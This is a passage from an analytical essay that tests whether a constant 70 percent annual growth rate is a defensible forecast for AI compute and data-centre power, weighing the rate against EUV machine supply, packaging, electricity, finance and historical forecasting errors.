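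After that, traffic roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko estimated it at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, or 13 to 23 times the level of four years earlier. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 25,000 over the same period. Network companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and several went bankrupt when the boom ended. Cheap capital contributed to the glut, as did equipment that sent more data through each fibre, but the supposed growth rate helped companies justify building.

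Internet traffic was still growing exponentially, so a constant-rate forecast would have worked well for those four years if it had used an annual growth factor of two instead of 12.5. Epoch AI corrected a smaller error of the same kind when it revised its seven-month doubling time.

### Growth that matched or beat the forecast

Gardner cites Steven Schnaars's review of 30 years of published business forecasts, which found that most were too high and that forecasts of accelerating growth had the largest errors. Moore's law is an exception. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, in 2022, has 80 billion. That is growth of 41 percent a year, or a doubling about every 24 months. Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years, applied from the first microprocessor onward, would have given 109 billion, which is 36 percent too high.

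Prices also fell steadily. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell about 39 percent a year for 38 years, a total drop by a factor of roughly 100 million. Computer memory became 36 percent cheaper each year and hard disks 44 percent.

Even so, Moore's first forecast, in 1965, did not give the lasting rate. He predicted a doubling every year for the next decade. Transistor prices also varied enough around their average that a five-year projection would typically miss by almost a factor of two, as the table of errors shows. Chipmakers used the trend as a shared schedule for developing new equipment, which helped to keep the rate constant. Buyers of AI chips have no such schedule for how much hardware to install.

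People remember Moore's law because it lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often trends last. It also describes how a product improves, while compute capacity depends on how many units companies buy. Purchases can grow much faster than chips improve for a few years, but money and electricity eventually limit them in a way that they did not limit the shrinking of transistors.

Recent forecasts of AI investment have mostly been too low, including AMD's 2023 forecasts when judged by its later figures. Dell'Oro Group has raised its forecast even more abruptly. In January 2026, it projected that worldwide capital spending on data centres would reach $1.7 trillion by 2030, according to tEDmag's *AI Boom Drives Data Center Capex to $1.7T by 2030*. TelecomTV's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* reports that by July the projection was more than $3 trillion.

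Most of the change in the 2030 forecast came from faster expected growth. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports that in June the firm raised its outlook for 2026 to more than $1 trillion. From a base of $1 trillion, spending would need to grow 14 percent a year to reach $1.7 trillion in 2030 and 32 percent a year to reach $3 trillion. If the January forecast started from a lower base, its growth rate was a little higher than 14 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft increased their data centre spending by 78 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

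The revision shows how far a professional forecast can move in six months, but not which forecast is more accurate, since nobody yet knows what companies will spend in 2030. Dell'Oro still expects growth to slow, based on supply constraints rather than the shape of the growth curve. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, the firm's research director Alex Cordovil sees delivery, not demand, as the open question, because equipment, construction workers, grid connections and local consent are all in short supply.

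## When a constant annual rate is defensible

A forecast such as "70 percent a year for five years" rests on an argument that forecasters seldom write out. In full, it has six premises:

1. The forecast states its unit, its starting value and date, and its end date.
2. The rate comes from data or from a model of supply, not just from the middle of a range.
3. The rate has been similar over different past periods.
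4. The horizon is short compared with the record behind the rate.
5. Whatever drives the growth can continue until the horizon.
6. The people who use the forecast can bear the error it is likely to have.

For AI compute, the fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy and needs the most evidence.

### The rate and its record

A forecaster can state the unit and the endpoints and still get the rate wrong. ABI Research gave both endpoints for its data centre forecast, but its growth rate was four percentage points higher than the rate calculated from them. Readers can find that error by redoing the calculation, which they can't do when a forecaster gives only a percentage.

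A supply model can be little more than a longer chain of guesses, but a forecaster can correct one part and keep the rest. In Dean's forecast, for example, the number of chips was about right, but the power per chip was too low by half.

The growth rate of capital spending, like that of Nvidia's sales, depends on the starting year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts yearly spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at $97 billion in 2020, $159 billion in 2022, $154 billion in 2023 and about $777 billion in 2026. The CAGR to 2026 is 72 percent from 2023, 49 percent from 2022 and 41 percent from 2020. A forecaster could get a rate near 70 percent by starting in 2023, the only year in the series when spending fell.

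Few data series on AI would pass a strict test of stability, so the test should depend on the length of the forecast. Growth of 72 percent a year gives about 1.5 times as much spending as growth of 41 percent after two years, and 2.6 times as much after five. The same difference between growth rates measured over different periods may therefore be tolerable in a two-year forecast but too large in a five-year one.

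Epoch AI's count of chip sales covers less than five years. Errors in the average growth rate outweigh yearly shocks once a forecast covers a longer period than the record. A two-year forecast is well within that limit, a five-year forecast is slightly beyond it, and a ten-year forecast can't be based on past growth alone. People who build power plants or chip factories need longer forecasts, so they have to base growth in later years on evidence about supply and money.

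### A headroom test

Suppose capacity can't plausibly exceed some limit L. A projection that starts at C₀ and grows at log rate k reaches the limit after

T = ln(L/C₀)/k years

If the power capacity of AI data centres grew 70 percent a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach about 430 GW after five years and 6,000 GW after ten. The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 3,500 GW. Data centre capacity would pass that level after about nine years (ln(3,500/30)/ln(1.7)).

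Data centres don't draw their full capacity all the time, but 6,000 GW of them running at 60 percent would still use more electricity than the whole world does now. Growth in the power supply wouldn't help much, because if the world's electricity use grew 3 percent a year, it would average about 4,700 GW after ten years.

The test works even when the limit is uncertain, because doubling the limit delays the date when growth reaches it by only one doubling time, which is 16 months at 70 percent annual growth. Other limits also apply much sooner than the world's entire electricity supply.

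### Longer lead times

Compute takes longer to add in larger amounts. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately but has to wait about half a year to buy $1 billion worth. A $3 billion project usually needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion may need a very large site or its own power plant, which takes two to three years. An investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

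Lead times slow growth if investors commit money in stages. They pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each stage takes longer than the one before. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years requires annual growth of 52 percent, compared with 120 percent at the earlier pace.

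The slowdown would be smaller if companies built faster or investors didn't wait. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI considered these possibilities and still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a milder one.

So far, investors have not waited for one expansion to earn back its cost before paying for the next. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The argument about construction times has held up better, especially for the factories and machines that make chips.

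### Packaging, memory and lithography

According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC does most of this work with a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Chipmakers could therefore make many more AI processors if they had enough packaging capacity and memory.

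Packaging capacity is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. The midpoints of Epoch AI's figures are about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, so capacity grew about 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025.

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a capacity of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, or growth of 2.1x. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, or growth of about 1.4x a year if TSMC reaches that level at the end of 2028.

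Packaging looks tight in 2027 on either schedule. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES that customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC that year. If capacity rises evenly, TSMC could package about 2 million. Some orders are already going to other packaging companies, so the shortage slows growth but doesn't stop it.

EUV lithography machines are a harder limit, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that producing a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips a year takes about three and a half machines. Each gigawatt needs about 55,000 of the most advanced processor wafers, 6,000 slightly older ones and 170,000 memory wafers. Many of these wafers need repeated EUV exposures, about 2 million in total, and one machine can make roughly 590,000 exposures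 a year.

Patel counted 250 to 300 machines already in use and expected 700 by the end of the decade. That would be enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if chipmakers used the machines for nothing else.

ASML has since raised its production plans. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 of its main EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports a plan for 110 machines a year by 2028, with perhaps a dozen more. Patel had not expected ASML to pass 100 a year until the end of the decade.

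The next table compares AI power, growing 70 percent a year from 30 GW, with the supply of machines. The supply figures assume 275 machines at the start of 2026, deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years, and 110 a year after that.

| Year | AI power at year end | Added during the year | Maximum if all EUV output went to AI | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51 GW | 21 GW | 88 GW | 24% |
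| 2027 | 87 GW | 36 GW | 109 GW | 33% |
| 2028 | 147 GW | 61 GW | 137 GW | 44% |
| 2029 | 251 GW | 103 GW | 169 GW | 61% |
| 2030 | 426 GW | 175 GW | 200 GW | 88% |
| 2031 | 724 GW | 298 GW | 231 GW | 129% |

In 2030, AI would need almost all the world's EUV output, leaving very little for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. In 2031, it would need more than the world's total output. These estimates are rough, partly because ASML keeps making its machines faster. But if the output of every machine rose 10 percent a year from 2026, AI's projected need would exceed the total just one year later, in 2032.

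ASML can't quickly change this. Jacob reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that it expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that the first phase of its new Dutch site will not be finished until 2029. A dozen extra machines a year from 2028 would raise the maximum for 2030 by only about 9 GW.

### Electricity and building sites

If the United States kept its 72 percent share of AI compute, it would need about 285 GW of the 396 GW that the 70 percent path adds by the end of 2030. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that by then, simpler grid connections could add 65 to 130 GW, faster permits 16 to 54 GW, and backup and on-site generation 11 to 106 GW. With better use of transmission lines, these reforms could add 92 to 297 GW in total. This capacity would be in addition to projects already planned, but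 other electricity users would need some of it too. AI growth of 70 percent a year would therefore probably require most of the reforms to succeed.

Dell'Oro Group's *Nearly 200 GW of Data Center Capacity to Be Added Through 2030* (2026) forecasts much less construction. Its total covers all data centres, not only those for AI. If all the added capacity were for AI, AI capacity would grow from 30 GW to about 230 GW, or 50 percent a year. The figure would be somewhat higher with cooling, which Dell'Oro Group leaves out.

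Dell'Oro Group expects the growth of yearly additions to peak in 2026, which is also incompatible with a constant annual rate of 70 percent. Additions would still grow by at least 10 percent a year through 2030, but the total would grow more and more slowly.

One of the causes is local opposition, which Dell'Oro Group finds is blocking or delaying a meaningful share of announced projects. One US state now has a moratorium on data centres. Dell'Oro has raised its forecasts sharply before and could do so again, but to match the 70 percent path it would have to double its estimate of additions and assume that all of them were for AI.

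### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for new data centres from the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 percent. It projected that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

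The projection was about right. CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that four large cloud companies together spent $25 billion more than their operating cash flow that quarter. Their capital spending had risen 108 percent in a year, while their cash flow had risen only 10 percent. Alphabet had negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row, after 22 years as a public company without a negative quarter. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that its shares fell 10 percent after hours, partly because of weak advertising sales.

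Companies can keep spending after this point if they borrow. All five in Epoch AI's analysis are profitable, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. According to FactSet (2026), they are also selling shares and leasing equipment on a large scale.

But the need for outside funding grows quickly. If spending grows 70 percent a year and cash flow grows 23 percent, the ratio of spending to cash flow rises by a factor of 1.38 (1.70/1.23) each year. Two years after the two are equal, spending is 1.9 times cash flow, and outside investors must provide almost half the money. After five years, spending is five times cash flow, and they must provide 80 percent.

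Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, including the chips. At that price, adding 175 GW in 2030 would cost about $8.8 trillion. That is about seven times the consensus forecast for hyperscalers' capital spending that year, which Vanguard reports as about $1.2 trillion.

The consensus forecast for hyperscaler spending from 2026 to 2030 totals $5.4 trillion, which would buy about 108 GW and bring AI capacity to 138 GW. That is growth of 36 percent a year. Five years of 70 percent growth would bring capacity to 426 GW. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms also buy AI hardware, but to make up the difference they would have to spend more than two and a half times as much as the hyperscalers. Finance is therefore a stronger objection to forecasting 70 percent growth in power than any shortage of machines.

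### Reasons growth could continue

Customers have already ordered a great deal of computing. According to CFi.CN's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026), Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have $2.5 trillion of unfilled orders. Fitzgerald reports that Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Some of ASML's customers want to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

These orders make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, but they don't support a constant growth rate. Google expects to turn just over half of its cloud backlog into revenue within two years, so the orders are informative mainly about that period. The four companies' combined backlog rose by $160 billion in the latest quarter, an annualised rate of about 30 percent. That is far slower than the growth in their capital spending, though one quarter is weak evidence.

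Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. By July, TSMC's estimate of the equipment it would need had reached 1.9 times the original figure. The consensus for 2030 could be wrong by as much, but doubling it would still leave spending far below $8.8 trillion.

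Upward revisions for 2026 can also lower the growth rate for later years, because that growth is measured from a higher base. Vanguard's consensus figures imply growth of 87 percent in 2026 but an average of about 11 percent a year over the following four years.

AI could speed up the growth of compute capacity. Google has used AI to lay out parts of its TPUs, and better design tools could give each chip more computing speed per watt or per wafer. This would raise growth in H100e more than growth in power, because better designs don't produce more EUV machines or grid connections. Dean expected only a small effect by the end of 2027. Epoch AI mentions that robots might build data centres faster and AI might improve project designs, but calls these ideas very speculative.

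### The cost of being wrong

Whether a rough forecast is good enough depends on how it will be used. By the end of 2030, AI power would reach 138 GW if hyperscalers' consensus spending were its only funding, and 426 GW if it grew 70 percent a year. Either figure is good enough for a maker of cooling equipment deciding whether its market will grow, but the roughly threefold difference is too large for a utility deciding how many power plants to build.

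Users can tolerate more error in a forecast if they can change their plans later. A company that leases data centre space for two years can correct its forecast when the lease ends. A utility can secure land and permits for several plants but order turbines for only one. Both options reduce the amount of money that depends on a five-year rate, though neither makes the rate more reliable.

### Two uses of a single rate

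A constant rate works over a short horizon because it matters little how growth is divided between the years. Suppose AI power grows 90 percent in one year and 52 percent in the next. The total increase is almost the same as at 70 percent a year, and AI power is only 12 percent higher at the end of the first year than it would be at the constant rate. Most forecasts of AI power have a larger error than that in their starting value.

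Over a longer horizon, a forecaster can model how growth slows and then summarise the result with a CAGR, as with the fading paths earlier. In Vanguard's consensus, for example, capital spending grows 87 percent in 2026 and about 42 percent in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. The CAGR over the five years from 2025 is 24 percent, which is a fair summary if the forecaster also mentions that most of the growth comes in the first two years. Applying the same rate from 2026 instead would give $1.8 trillion in 2030, about 50 percent above the consensus forecast.

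### Four forecasts judged

A constant annual rate is defensible for forecasting world AI power over two years, and 70 percent is a reasonable choice. Total installed AI computing speed grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Adjusting for an efficiency gain of 35 to 40 percent suggests that power grew about 90 percent, so a rate of 70 percent allows for some slowing. At that rate, capacity would reach 87 GW at the end of 2027.

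There should be enough chips to fill the 36 GW that the 70 percent path adds in 2027. DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI chips that year, so the new capacity would provide about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself would use about 550 watts of that, and the rest of the data centre would use the remainder. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and newer chips use more, so 26 million chips would more than fill the new capacity.

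Companies are also already building sites. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre had 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, and the largest one planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, which is growth of about 2.7x a year in computing speed. The largest sites take under two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so developers have to start most of the capacity for the end of 2027 before the end of 2026.

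The funding is less certain. The 57 GW added over the two years would cost about $2.8 trillion, and the consensus forecast is that hyperscalers will spend $1.9 trillion. For the capacity forecast to hold, other buyers would have to provide nearly $1 trillion and developers would have to connect their sites on time. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. With hyperscaler spending alone, power would grow about 50 percent a year.

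Growth in AI power of 70 percent a year for five years is not defensible as a central forecast. It would require AI to take almost 90 percent of EUV output in 2030, investors to provide about $8.8 trillion that year, and the United States to connect roughly 285 GW of new AI capacity. A forecaster could still use it as a high scenario in which AI earns enough to attract that much money. Hyperscaler spending and Dell'Oro Group's construction forecast suggest growth of 36 to 50 percent a year, or roughly 140 to 230 GW in 2030. Even in that range, growth would probably be fast at first and slower later, so a forecaster should model the path and report its CAGR.

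A forecast of 70 percent annual growth in H100e for five years is much easier to achieve and may well be too low. The stock would reach 284 million H100e at the end of 2030. At that rate it would be 34 million at the end of 2026, but it is already on course for 42 million to 50 million.

For the stock to grow only 14.2-fold over the five years, annual sales of computing speed would have to grow about 50 percent a year on average, a third of the recent rate of 150 percent. Sales would grow that fast if spending on AI chips rose in line with the hyperscaler consensus and performance per dollar improved about 14 percent a year. If performance per dollar instead improved 30 percent a year, nearer the historical rate, the stock would reach 440 million H100e, a CAGR of 86 percent.

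Power is not an obstacle either, since 284 million H100e would need about 95 GW if efficiency improves 35 percent a year. Seventy percent is therefore defensible as a cautious five-year CAGR for H100e, though not as the growth rate for each year. It would be too high if spending fell well below the consensus or if rising prices for memory and packaging cancelled most of the improvement in chips.

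Ten years of 70 percent annual growth in AI power would require several times more EUV machines than ASML plans to build and more electricity than the world now uses. No plausible improvement in permits or finance would make that a reasonable forecast.

The same rate for H100e is physically possible, but the earlier figure of about 300 GW for 4 billion H100e assumes that efficiency improves 35 percent a year for a decade, a 20-fold gain. At 15 percent a year, the same stock would need about 1,500 GW. The result therefore depends mainly on chips that nobody has designed yet. A ten-year figure is useful as one of several scenarios, each with its own assumptions about spending and efficiency, but past growth can't justify it as a forecast.

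### What to report with a growth rate

Readers can judge a growth rate if the forecaster gives six pieces of information with it. The table gives these for the two-year forecast of AI power.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Gigawatts of AI data centre capacity worldwide, including cooling |
| Base value and date | 30 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Horizon | Two years, to the end of 2027 |
| Source of the rate | Growth in computing speed to mid-2026 divided by efficiency gains, lowered from about 90 to 70 percent because of limits on finance and delivery |
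| Low and high paths | 50 percent a year (68 GW) and 90 percent a year (108 GW), around a central figure of 87 GW |
| Observation that would trigger revision | Capacity outside 45 to 57 GW at the end of 2026, or hyperscaler spending plans for 2027 below $1 trillion |

The trigger should be something forecasters can observe well before the horizon. For longer forecasts, Enverus' *The Binding Constraint* (2026) proposes five signals of chip supply to check every quarter, including orders for EUV machines and the use of packaging capacity. ASML delivers its machines more than a year after customers order them, so a fall in orders would be visible long before it reduced the number of chips.
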